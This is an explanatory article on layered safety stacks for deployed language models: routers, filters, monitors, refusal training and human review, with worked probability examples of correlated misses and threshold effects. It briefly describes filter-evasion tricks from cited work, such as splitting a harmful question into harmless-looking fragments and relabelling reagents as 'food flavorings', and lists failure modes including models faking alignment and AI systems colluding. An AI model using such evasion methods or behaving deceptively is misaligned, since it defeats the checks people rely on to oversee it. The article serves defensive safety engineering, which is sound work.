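# Combining model routing with filters, monitors and refusal training in deployed language model systems

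## How a layered system handles a request

Deployed language models usually have other software between them and the user. A router may pick which of several models answers, because the strong ones are expensive and most requests are easy. Classifiers check requests and answers for harmful content. Monitors search whole conversations or accounts for signs of misuse, and employees investigate what the monitors find. The developer also trains the model to decline certain requests.

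Developers divide these layers differently. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post on preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with "threat disruption" as protections against cyber abuse. The contents list of OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 includes a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual account holders, and trust-based access.

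### One request, from input to review

In a hypothetical case, a graduate student uploads a published paper on a bacterial toxin and asks an assistant why the purification step yields so little protein. The question is routine laboratory troubleshooting, but it is closely related to information that a developer would not give to everyone.

The request first reaches an input filter. A *filter* is a classifier or guard model that labels a request or an answer as harmful or harmless and can stop it. It computes a score and acts when the score is above a *threshold* that the developer sets. The filter may check much more than the sentence the student typed. On a help page for its Claude models, Anthropic lists memory, connected services, search results and files among the things its checks review, so the uploaded paper alone could trigger a block. That would be a *false alarm*, a flag on something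 harmless. A *miss* is the opposite error, in which something harmful gets through.

An input filter runs before the model has written an answer, and attackers exploit this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes people who split a harmful question into pieces that each looked harmless, scattered them through a computer program, and told the model to reassemble them.

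If the filter lets the student's request through, a *router* chooses which model will answer it. In the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI describes a router that picks between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any stated wish, such as "think hard about this". This kind of router only directs requests and cannot block or rewrite anything. It must also add little overhead, and *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey by Moslem and Kelleher (2026), treats negligible overhead as a requirement. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, built one version of their router on a text encoder of only 4 million parameters, because the encoders in earlier work were nearly as big as the smallest models available and delayed the first word of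 the answer.

The router takes little compute, but it matters for safety. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), which proposes a way to score whole deployments, calls a production router a safety policy because the router determines how much competence, evidence and oversight each request gets.

A request that isn't flagged or deferred goes to the *primary model*, which receives the whole conversation. *Refusal training* has taught this model to decline harmful requests without an extra component having to run. Because it also writes the answer, it has options that a classifier lacks. It can explain the general chemistry and leave out a detail, or ask the student what the protein is for. Refusal training takes work from the developer, and users go without an answer whenever the model declines something it should have answered.

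An output filter then checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off partway. If the filter receives only the answer, attackers can evade it by disguising the content. Cunningham and colleagues report attackers who had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless to a classifier that receives only the answer. They address this with an exchange filter, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

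Filters add computation and wrongly refuse some requests, but the published figures for both have fallen quickly. Anthropic's first pair of input and output classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computation needed to serve the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The exchange filter used about 50% more computation than such a pair. Cunningham and colleagues then put a linear probe in front of it. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers the primary model has already computed while writing, so running it adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on production traffic, with the system scoring exchanges in the background, the probe sent about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The two together flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal, or about one in 110 of those the probe sent on. So many false alarms are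 acceptable because each one only triggers a second check, which the user doesn't notice. The combined system used about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange filter alone.

OpenAI built a similar system for biology on GPT-5's reasoning models. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor design, a fast classifier identifies the topic, and a reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the response.

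A *monitor* watches conversations or actions and raises flags for review or enforcement. It can examine a longer stretch than a filter does, such as forty tool calls in a row, none of which looks wrong on its own. OpenAI describes a monitor for its own internal workloads that runs detectors on every token a model produces and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which review the full sequence of activity and need far more computation. The company aims for an alert within 30 minutes. By then the student would have read the answer, so a monitor on that schedule protects only against later steps. Other safeguards act sooner. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards for Astra can pause or end an activity when they detect serious misalignment, and that OpenAI concedes they will sometimes interrupt legitimate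 work. *Exstill* adds, citing OpenAI, that this kind of monitoring takes significant computation.

Human reviewers are the last layer. OpenAI states in *Our commitment to community safety* that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, and that it can withdraw access. A reviewer would probably clear the student quickly after seeing the paper, the question and the account's history together. But reviewers are slow and expensive, and can look at only a tiny part of the traffic. Abbas and colleagues also point to evidence that reviewers, including experts, rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions.

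### Choosing a model before or after the first answer

A system can choose its model in two ways. It can decide based on the request alone, before any model starts answering, as the GPT-5 router does. Or it can run a *cascade*, in which a component that uses little compute acts first and one that uses more follows only when needed. In a cascade of models, the first model answers, the system scores the answer, and a stronger model takes over if the score is too low. The probe and classifier above form a cascade of filters that works the same way.

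For language models, the cascade goes back to *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which trained a small model to score each answer and called the next model in the list whenever the score fell below a threshold. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early learned method for choosing the model before generation. It used people's votes between pairs of answers to train a router that predicts how likely people are to prefer the strong model's answer and sends the request to that model when the probability is high enough.

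The first method runs only one model per request but has to judge the request without seeing an answer. A cascade has an answer to judge, but each escalated request incurs the cost of both models, a drawback that *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) stresses for tasks on which small models often fail. If the cheap model costs $c_A$ per request, the strong one costs $c_C$, and a share $e$ of requests escalates, the cascade costs $c_A + e\,c_C$ per request on average, excluding the scorer. This is less than the cost of sending everything to the strong model only while $e < 1 - c_A/c_C$. When the strong model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one, the cascade saves money until 96% of requests escalate; when it costs twice as much, the limit is 50%.

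Both methods rest on one rule. For a request $x$, estimate how good each model's answer would be, $\hat q_i(x)$, and what it would cost, $\hat c_i(x)$. Then pick the model with the highest value of

$$\hat q_i(x) - \lambda\,\hat c_i(x).$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much quality the operator will give up to save one unit of cost, so a tight budget means a large $\lambda$. The router scores each model by its estimated quality minus $\lambda$ times its cost, and picks the model with the highest score. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, prove that no routing strategy does better than this for a given budget and given estimates, provided that a suitably weighted coin toss settles ties. In their example, two models cost 0.9 and 1.0, and $\lambda$ is 1. On mathematics, the estimated qualities are 0.8 and 0.5, so the first model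 wins with a score of −0.1 against −0.5. On code, the qualities are reversed and the second model wins. On general questions, the qualities are 0.8 and 0.9, so both models score −0.1 and tie.

The paper treats a cascade as the same problem solved again after each answer, using better estimates each time to decide whether to stop or run another model. It also proposes a hybrid, cascade routing, which may start with any model and move to any other. The proof depends on the quality estimates $\hat q$, and if these are wrong, the rule will consistently pick the wrong model.

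*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses an illustrative price list in which the top model costs 25 times as much as the smallest. Sending 5% of requests to the top model and the rest to the smallest cuts the bill by a factor of about 11, compared with sending every request to the top model. If only 2% go to the top model, the factor is about 17, but it falls to 1.46 if each of those requests is a hundred times as long as the others, and hard requests do tend to be long.

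In their more worrying example, a cheap model answers 99% of questions correctly. The remaining 1% are all one kind of question about drug interactions, which it always gets wrong. A router that has to keep 99% of the top model's average quality can meet that target exactly by sending every question to the cheap model.

So the rule needs to account for consequences. Abbas and colleagues start with the price of the first run and add the chance of a retry times its price, the chance of human review times its price, and the probability of each kind of failure times the damage it would do. They leave out harms that nobody can defensibly price and instead set a fixed limit on their probability.

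### Three reasons to hand a request on

*Deferral* means passing a request from the model that would otherwise answer it to another model or to a person. Operators defer requests for three reasons, and the student's question shows how much these can differ.

One reason is cost. If the question looks easy, a cheap model gets it.

A system can also use *escalation*, which means deferring a request to a stronger, more expensive model or to a person, to get better judgement. The hope is that the stronger model can distinguish a failed protein preparation from an attempt to make a weapon, where a small model would react to the word "toxin".

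The third is to withhold capability. In a *fallback*, the system passes a request flagged by a safeguard to a less capable model, which should be less useful to the student if they are lying. Anthropic does this with some requests to its Claude Fable models.

Escalation sends a request to a stronger model and fallback sends it to a weaker one, yet people defend both as the safer choice. The expected harm from a harmful request is the chance that the model complies multiplied by the damage its answer can do. A stronger model with better judgement is less likely to comply, while a weaker model can do less damage if it does. Suppose the strong model complies with 2% of harmful requests and the weak one with 10%. If the strong model's help is ten times as damaging, as it might be for finding holes in software, its expected harm is twice the weak model's, so the weak model is safer. Giving bad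 advice to someone in crisis takes no special skill, so either model could do about the same damage. In that case the strong model is safer, with a fifth of the weak model's expected harm.

In real models, strength and resistance to misuse are separate properties. Among the twelve models that Zhang and colleagues ranked, the model ranked first on security was ninth on usefulness, and the model ranked fourth on usefulness was ninth on security. An operator who wants a safer model therefore has to measure each candidate's compliance with harmful requests, because price and size are poor guides to it.

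### What reaches the user

If a filter blocks the student's request, no answer comes, or an answer breaks off halfway. The student may get a notice but has nobody to argue with, and can only reword the question without knowing which part of the paper caused the trouble. A refusal comes from the model, inside the conversation. It can give a reason, and the student can reply that this is a thesis project and perhaps get an answer after all. (So can someone who is lying.)

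A classifier's block and the model's own refusal may look nearly alike to a customer's software. In its billing guide for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notes that both arrive with the stop reason "refusal", and that a separate field identifies the classifier.

With deferral, the student gets an answer from a different model. The developer decides whether to tell the student about the switch. Anthropic displays a notice after a fallback and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it, but a router used only to cut costs can switch models without any notice. Users of some Claude models can also turn off automatic switching. According to Anthropic, the conversation then pauses, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a less capable model.

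After a false alarm, the student thus gets no answer under blocking, has to do some extra typing under refusal, and gets another model's answer under fallback, which may be no worse for an easy question. Abbas and colleagues draw a related distinction between abstaining and refusing: a system that should not yet answer can still ask for missing information, look up a source, call a stronger model or a person, or withhold only the irreversible step.

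Developers can test each part separately. They can check how often the router picks the better model, how many harmful requests the filter misses, and how often the model refuses requests it should refuse. But good results on each test don't show that the whole system behaves well. Abbas and colleagues warn that a router may predict average preferences well and still send the most dangerous cases down the cheap path; a checker with a strong overall score may miss the small class of errors that leads to irreversible actions.

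## How misses and false alarms combine in theory

Suppose a hypothetical system receives 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and checks each with a filter that misses 10% of the harmful requests and flags 2% of the harmless ones. The filter lets 100 harmful requests through and stops 1,980 harmless ones. The developer then adds a second filter with the same error rates, and the system stops any request that either filter flags.

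### Why misses multiply and false alarms add up

A harmful request now gets through only if both filters miss it. If their misses are independent, a miss by the first filter gives no information about whether the second will also miss. The second filter then misses 10% of the 100 requests that got past the first, and 10 remain. The *joint miss rate*, which is the share of harmful cases that every safeguard in a stack misses, is the product of the separate miss rates:

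$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

False alarms work the other way, because a single flag is enough to stop a request. A harmless request gets an answer only if every filter passes it. If the filters raise false alarms independently at rates $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the share of harmless requests that they stop is

$$1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n).$$

For two filters at 2%, this comes to 3.96%, or about 3,920 of the 99,000 harmless requests. When the rates are small, the result is close to their sum. Ten such filters would stop about 18% of harmless requests.

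So each new filter raises about as many false alarms as the last but stops far fewer harmful requests. The first filter stops 900 harmful requests and raises 1,980 false alarms, or 2.2 for each harmful request stopped. The second stops 90 more and raises another 1,940 false alarms, or about 22 for each. A third would stop 9 more, with about 211 false alarms for each.

*CivicShield* (2026), a proposed design for protecting government chatbots, applies the second rule to its own layers. If each layer could block a query by itself, together they would refuse 7.8% of legitimate queries, which the paper calls unacceptable for public services. A flag therefore only raises a running risk score, and the paper assumes that about 30% of flagged queries would be blocked. However, a harmful query that only one layer recognises may also stay below the blocking score.

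The extreme version of this is to stop a request only when both filters flag it. Medical statisticians have studied the same choice for decades. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes an OR rule, which needs one positive test for a diagnosis, and an AND rule, which needs both. With two independent filters, the AND rule cuts the false alarms to about 40 but lets 190 harmful requests through, nearly twice as many as one filter alone. Anthropic uses an AND rule when it follows a low-compute probe with a classifier. Any harmful request the probe misses gets through, so the developer has to set the probe to miss very few.

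### When two filters miss the same requests

Independence is a strong assumption. To measure how far two filters depart from it, take every harmful request and write 1 for each filter that misses it and 0 for each that catches it. The *phi coefficient*, φ, is the ordinary correlation between the two resulting columns. If each filter misses a share $p$, each column has variance $p(1-p)$, and the covariance of the two columns is the joint miss rate minus $p^2$. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives φ, and rearranging gives

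$$\text{joint miss rate} = p^2 + \varphi\,p(1-p).$$

The rate is $p^2$ when φ is 0, because the misses are independent, and rises to $p$ when φ is 1, because the second filter then misses exactly the same requests as the first.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found a median φ of 0.43 for pairs of language-model judges checking agents' actions, when a referral to a human counted as a miss. With that value, the joint miss rate in the example is 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.0487, so about 49 harmful requests get through both filters. The second filter misses only 10% of harmful requests overall, but it misses nearly half of the 100 that got past the first.

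This is almost five times the 10 that would get through if the filters' misses were independent, but still half of what one filter lets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, stress that correlation reduces the gain from a second layer but doesn't remove it, as long as that layer blocks something the first admits. Whatever the correlation, the joint miss rate can't exceed the lowest single miss rate, because a request that gets past every layer has got past the best one. Eslamimehr (2026) states this bound for a proposed safety architecture in *SAGE*. Both results assume that adding a layer leaves the others' decisions unchanged.

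Correlated false alarms benefit users, because two filters that flag many of the same harmless requests stop fewer of them in total. If φ is also 0.43 on harmless requests, the two filters stop about 3,090 of them, compared with 3,920 if their false alarms were independent. The second filter adds 43% fewer catches and 43% fewer false alarms than it would under independence, so it still produces about 22 false alarms for each extra catch.

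| When the system stops a request | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One filter flags it | 100 | 1,980 |
| Either of two filters flags it, φ = 0 | 10 | 3,920 |
| Either of two filters flags it, φ = 0.43 | 49 | 3,086 |
| Both filters flag it, φ = 0 | 190 | 40 |
| Both filters flag it, φ = 0.43 | 151 | 874 |

Two filters' errors can be correlated to different degrees on harmful and harmless requests. As Fanshawe and colleagues' review explains for medical tests, correlation among the sick lowers the share of cases that an OR rule catches, while correlation among the healthy reduces its false alarms. Both effects reverse under an AND rule. Under the OR rule, the best partner for an existing filter therefore misses different harmful requests but wrongly flags the same harmless ones. A single figure for how "diverse" two filters are doesn't show on which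 kind of request they differ.

Safeguards that refuse many of the same benign prompts when tested separately can lose that overlap when they run together. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the separate refusals of seven safeguards and expected the full stack to refuse 60% of a set of benign prompts, compared with 81% if the refusals were independent. The stack refused 83%, partly because some layers changed what others received.

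For filters with different miss rates, the formula becomes

$$p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here φ can't reach 1, because a filter that misses 5% of requests can't miss exactly the same ones as a filter that misses 20%. Yang gives the highest possible value, which for this pair is 0.46. At that value, the second filter misses every request that the first misses. A φ of 0.43 therefore means moderate overlap for two filters with equal miss rates but almost complete overlap for these two, so comparisons between pairs should also report the maximum.

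The formula also requires both filters to judge the same request. Testers often attack each safeguard separately, with prompts optimised against it, and then compare which harmful tasks succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that both safeguards may fail on the same task, such as bomb-making, but on different prompts, each of which the other safeguard would have stopped. Using the correlation between these task-level results in the formula could give a joint miss rate that is much too high or much too low.

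### Where correlation comes from

Filters can miss the same requests even if separate teams built them from separate data, because some requests are harder to detect than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests are disguised, for example as a code puzzle, and each filter misses 70% of these and 3.3% of the plain ones. Each filter then misses 70 + 30 = 100 requests, or 10%, as before. If the two filters' misses are independent within each group, both miss 49 of the disguised requests and one plain one, 50 in all, which gives a φ of 0.44. About 34 requests would still get past a third filter of the same kind, whereas the multiplication rule applied to the overall 10% rate gives one.

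Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams each write a version. *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software* gave a probability model for independently designed components whose errors coincide. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this line of work to computer security. They note that two versions that each fail once in a thousand uses would fail together once in a million if they were independent, but that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct". In the models they discuss, receiving the same inputs is enough to make the versions' failures positively correlated. In experiments, systems built from several versions were much less reliable than independence predicted, but still much more reliable on average than a single version.

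Littlewood and Strigini allow for layers that do better than independent ones. If developers know which requests one layer tends to miss, they can make the next layer especially good at catching them. In the example, developers could replace the second filter with one that catches every disguised request and misses 11% of the plain ones. The new filter would still miss 100 requests in total, so testing it alone would show no improvement, but the two filters together would miss only about three.

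Sometimes a shared cause defeats every layer at once, such as a cipher that no filter can read or an outage in a service they all use. Eslamimehr gives such an event a probability of at most γ and assumes that the layers are otherwise independent. The joint miss rate is then at most

$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,p_1p_2\cdots p_n,$$

where each $p$ is the miss rate in the absence of the shared cause. If γ is 2% and each filter misses 10% of the rest, two filters may let up to 30 of 1,000 harmful requests through, and no number of additional filters can guarantee fewer than 20. The developer can then improve the guarantee only by removing the shared cause or making it rarer. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual number could be lower if one of the layers sometimes withstands the shared cause.

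The 49 requests that get past two filters are a small share of the harmful traffic only while people don't know which requests work. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability can be used to describe deliberate attacks, because a system's owner can't predict when the next new attack will succeed. But they distinguish the first use of a security hole from later uses, since intruders may exploit a known hole intensively until someone fixes it. A joint miss rate measured on ordinary traffic is therefore much less accurate after attackers find a hole.

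### Dung and Mai's argument about shared failure conditions

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to the methods that developers use, or might use, to make models safe in the first place. They first compare one technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 0.1 if they always fail together, which is ten times the risk of relying on the single technique.

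They then examine which techniques depend on the same conditions. They take seven techniques and seven *failure modes*, by which they mean conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. The failure modes are:

- developers' unwillingness or inability to bear the cost of safety
- extreme or sudden gains in capability
- models that start pretending to be aligned early in their development
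- collusion between AI systems
- *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training, such as on insecure code, produces bad behaviour in many other areas
- tasks on which judging an answer is about as hard as producing it
- alignment training that generalises in dangerous ways.

Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor are all easy to add to present training methods. In Dung and Mai's assessment, these three techniques share five of the seven failure modes, because they all fit into the same training process and all depend on someone or something judging outputs correctly. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, and representation engineering, which changes how a model represents concepts internally, complement each other much better. Together they leave only one failure mode uncovered, dangerous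 generalisation, if developers can combine them at all.

Dung and Mai conclude that if the main techniques fail under the same conditions, the risk of catastrophe is higher than the number of safeguards suggests, and developers should proceed more cautiously. They also conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances over a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest. The filter example supports this second conclusion, since adding a filter with a 10% miss rate and a φ of 0.43 leaves 49 harmful requests, while adding an independent one with a 30% miss rate leaves 30.

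The argument for checking shared causes is sound, but the assessments are provisional. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and their list of failure modes incomplete. Some of their table entries also conflict with their discussion. For example, they list iterated amplification, a method in which a person breaks tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the discussion they describe it as possibly prone to both. They cover training methods but not monitoring, so applying their result to filters and monitors relies on analogy.

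Two techniques that share a failure mode also need not have perfectly correlated failures. Both may be vulnerable to sudden capability gains, but one may still hold when such a gain occurs. Estimating risk from the table would require measuring how often each condition arises and how often all the techniques then fail. If a condition arose in 1% of cases and defeated all ten techniques in half of those, it would contribute a risk of 0.5%. That is 50 million times the one in ten billion that independence gives, and one-twentieth of the 10% that perfect correlation gives.

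### Blocking compared with fallback

When a filter misses a harmful request, the primary model may still refuse it. Suppose that, in the earlier example with one filter, the primary model answers 20% of the harmful requests it receives. Without the filter, it gives 200 harmful answers. With the filter blocking what it flags, 100 harmful requests reach the model and it answers 20 of them.

Now let the system pass flagged requests to a fallback model that answers 5% of the harmful ones. The 900 harmful requests that the filter caught produce 45 harmful answers, and the 20 from the primary model remain, for a total of 65. In return, the 1,980 harmless requests that the filter wrongly flagged get an answer instead of a block, provided the fallback model doesn't refuse them too. With $H$ harmful requests, a filter miss rate $p$, and answer rates $a$ for the primary model and $b$ for the fallback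 model, the totals are

$$\text{blocking: } H\,p\,a \qquad\qquad \text{fallback: } H\,[\,p\,a + (1-p)\,b\,].$$

Fallback always gives $H(1-p)b$ more harmful answers than blocking. In this example, it gives 45 more harmful answers, but 1,980 harmless users get some answer, which is 44 users for each additional harmful answer. That is probably a good trade for questions about household chemicals, but it may well not be for questions about nerve agents.

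Both totals assume that the primary model answers the same share of the requests the filter missed as of harmful requests in general. That assumption is optimistic, because a disguise that gets a request past the filter may also get it past the model. Suppose the model answers 50% of the missed requests, while its overall rate stays at 20%. Blocking then leaves 50 harmful answers and fallback leaves 95, while the total without a filter is still 200. In this case, the failures of the filter and of the model's refusal training are correlated, with a φ of 0.25. The gap between blocking and fallback is still 45, because it depends only on how the fallback model handles flagged requests. A developer should therefore measure the fallback model's rate, here 5%, on flagged requests. A rate from a general set of harmful prompts could be too high, since the filter tends to catch the obvious cases,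 which are also easier for a model to refuse.

A second filter helps less when flagged requests go to a fallback model than when they are blocked. If the two filters miss independently and the primary model again answers 20% of what reaches it, adding the second filter reduces harmful answers from 20 to 2 with blocking, but only from 65 to about 52 with fallback. Even a perfect filter would leave 50, because every harmful request would then go to a fallback model that answers 5% of them. Improving the fallback model's refusals therefore helps more here than improving detection. Lowering its answer rate from 5% to 2%, with only the original filter, would reduce the total to 38 without flagging any more harmless requests.

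These totals count every harmful answer equally, however much help it gives, so they leave out the benefit of using a less capable fallback model. If an answer from the fallback model did a tenth of the damage of one from the primary model, the 65 answers would do as much damage as 24.5 from the primary model, slightly more than the 20 under blocking.

Eslamimehr offers a score that could replace the count. A refusal scores 0. Any other response to a harmful request gets up to four points each for being specific, actionable and convincing, and its score is the total divided by 12. A vague answer with one point for each quality scores 0.25, and a complete, usable one scores 1. But adding scores across requests treats four vague answers as equal to one complete answer. This is reasonable for minor fraud but misleading for a weapon, where four vague answers may be no help.

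## Why separately tuned thresholds stop fitting together

Suppose a developer adds a monitor to the hypothetical system that receives 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful. The monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 2% of harmless ones. On the full traffic, it raises 900 correct flags and 1,980 false alarms, so about 31% of the flagged requests that reviewers open are harmful.

The developer later puts a filter in front of the monitor. The filter has the same error rates as the monitor, and the two make errors independently. Only 100 harmful requests and 97,020 harmless ones now reach the monitor, which raises 90 correct flags and about 1,940 false alarms. Although the monitor has not changed, only 4% of its flags are correct, and reviewers open about 23 cases to find one harmful request.

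### How one layer changes the next layer's traffic

This is a *selection effect*: each layer removes some requests, so the next one receives a different mix from the one its developers tuned it on. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\text{harmful requests received}}{\text{harmless requests received}} \times \frac{0.90}{0.02}.$$

The last factor, 45, depends only on the monitor. The filter reduces the share of harmful requests reaching the monitor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 970. If a monitor score of 50% was accurate on the full traffic, a request with the same score after filtering has only about a 9% chance of being harmful. The developer could raise the monitor's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then miss more of the 100 harmful requests that only it can still catch.

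The selection effect can make a loss of safety look like an improvement. Suppose the filter team raises the filter's threshold after complaints, so that it misses 30% of harmful requests and flags only 0.5% of harmless ones. The share of the monitor's flags that are correct rises from 4% to 12%, which reviewers will probably welcome, but the number of harmful requests that get past both layers also rises, from 10 to 30.

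An earlier layer may also leave the later one with the hardest cases. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a pipeline built on Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question the developer writes. Jev scored each prompt for harmfulness. The pipeline blocked prompts that scored 0.90 or more and let those below 0.30 through. For prompts in between, the primary model wrote an answer and Jev checked it. Of 970 test prompts, 79 got this second check, which blocked the answers to 7 of 36 harmful prompts (19%) and 6 of 43 harmless ones (14%), so it barely separated the two groups. However, some answers to the harmful prompts may have been harmless, because the primary model was small and didn't always give real help.

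### How a cost setting changes safety

Suppose a weak model answers 30% of the harmful requests it receives and a strong model answers 5%. A router sends 20% of all traffic to the weak model. Of every 1,000 harmful requests, the weak model answers 60 and the strong one 40, or 100 in total. To save money, the operator changes the router's cost coefficient, λ, and 80% of traffic now goes to the weak model. The total rises to 250, although the operator hasn't changed any safety component and each model would still get the same result on its own safety test.

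If a filter in front of the router misses 10% of harmful requests, the change raises harmful answers from 10 to 25. The filter would have to miss only 4% to bring the number back to 10. The right threshold for the filter therefore depends on a cost setting that another team may control.

This example assumes that the router divides harmful requests in the same proportions as other requests. If the change moved only harmless requests, there would still be 100 harmful answers without the filter. If it sent every harmful request to the weak model, there would be 300. Overall traffic shares don't show where the router sends harmful requests, so an operator needs to measure this.

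### Whether the filter comes before or after the router

A filter that runs before the router has to use one threshold for every model. Suppose a harmful answer does damage $D$, a false alarm costs $F$, and a model answers a share $a$ of harmful requests. If a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, blocking it prevents an average damage of $p\,a\,D$ and costs $(1-p)F$. Blocking is worthwhile when

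$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{F}{aD}.$$

If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is about 3% for the weak model and 17% for the strong one, so no single threshold is best for both. The best thresholds would be the same only if the strong model's harmful answers did six times as much damage as the weak model's.

Placing the filter after the router lets the operator set a threshold for each model. But the router then can't use the filter's score to send suspicious requests to a particular model. The requests each threshold applies to also change whenever the operator adjusts the router.

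The operator can avoid some of this by running the safety checks and topic classification in parallel. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a router that does this for jailbreak and personal data detection, then applies rules to the combined results. An operator could, for example, use strict jailbreak detection only for financial questions. If a safety check fires, the system replies immediately without calling a model. Running the checks in parallel adds only the delay of the slower one, rather than the sum of both. An output filter still has to wait for a model's answer, so the traffic it receives depends on the router's choice, whatever order the earlier components run in.

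### Replaced models and overloaded systems

An output filter's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answer. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran guard models on answers that ten language models gave to jailbreak prompts. One guard, Llama-Guard3, had an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are correct, ranging from 60.0 on answers by Llama2 to 91.2 on answers by Starling. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy ranged from 17.1% to 36.5%. Some of the variation in F1 may come from differences in how often the models gave harmful answers, because F1 falls when fewer answers are harmful, even if the guard's error rates stay the same. These guards and models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but an operator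 who changes the primary model still has to retest the output filter.

The dependence is stronger for classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, as Anthropic's linear probe does. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple toxicity classifier on such numbers, then added noise to imitate a model update. The chance that the classifier scored a toxic comment above a harmless one fell from 85–90% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator watching only confidence could easily miss the failure.

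The experiment used added noise in place of a real update. Sahoo and colleagues equate this noise with a turn of about one degree, but their formula adds it to each of roughly 900 coordinates, which would turn the vector by about 30 degrees. The result therefore doesn't show that a small real update would break a classifier. But a broken classifier can remain confident, as the experiment shows, and that is reason enough to retest classifiers with labelled examples after every update.

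Routers have the same problem, which Moslem and Kelleher call router staleness. The work needed to fix it depends on the design. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) describes a policy that divides requests into 21 cells and picks from 14 models for each. Adding or removing one model requires refitting all 21 cells. *Federate the Router* (2026) withheld three models during training and added them later, after testing them on only 10% of each client's prompts. Those tests estimated only accuracy and cost, so a new model could join the router quickly, before anyone had measured how many harmful requests it answers.

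Providers sometimes make changes without the operator's involvement. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone labels examples, which may take days or weeks. It proposes an alarm that detects when incoming requests no longer resemble the classifier's tuning data. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for monitors that compare an agent's reasoning with a stored baseline. When the underlying model changes, the operator would suspend the agent, discard the baseline, and reinstate the agent only after building and validating a new baseline. This is safe but expensive, and is probably easier to justify for an agent that moves money than for one that summarises meetings.

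Heavy traffic can change a stack for a few hours at a time. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system close to its resource limit may shorten the context, retrieve fewer documents or disable a verifier, which checks an answer before release. Suppose two independent safeguards together let 10 of 1,000 harmful requests through, and one alone lets 100 through. If the operator switches the other off during busy hours that carry 20% of traffic, the total rises to 28. It could rise further if attackers learn when the busy hours are or create the load themselves.

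A fixed lower limit can restrict this kind of loosening. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) describes a system that reuses stored answers for similar questions and accepts looser matches when a model is overloaded. The required similarity never falls below a set minimum, such as 0.80, and the system loosens less if wrong matches become too common. That threshold is unrelated to safety, but an operator could also set a minimum level of checking for a verifier, and delay or decline requests when there isn't enough capacity to meet it.

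### When to defer, in theory

All these examples have the same cause: the best setting for one part depends on what the others do. The theory of *learning to defer* makes this dependence explicit. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced it for a model that can either decide a case or pass it to a decision-maker outside its developers' control. Under the older approach, rejection learning, the model pays the same penalty for every case it passes on. Learning to defer uses the loss that the next decision-maker would incur on that particular case. If $s_i$ is 1 when the model passes on case $i$ and 0 when it keeps it, training minimises

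$$\sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell_{M,i} + s_i\,(\ell_{D,i} + \gamma)\big],$$

where $\ell_M$ is the model's loss, $\ell_D$ the decision-maker's, and $\gamma$ the cost of passing a case on. Rejection learning is the special case in which $\ell_D$ is the same for every case.

Madras and colleagues illustrate the difference with skin cancer. A model may be poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and so pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

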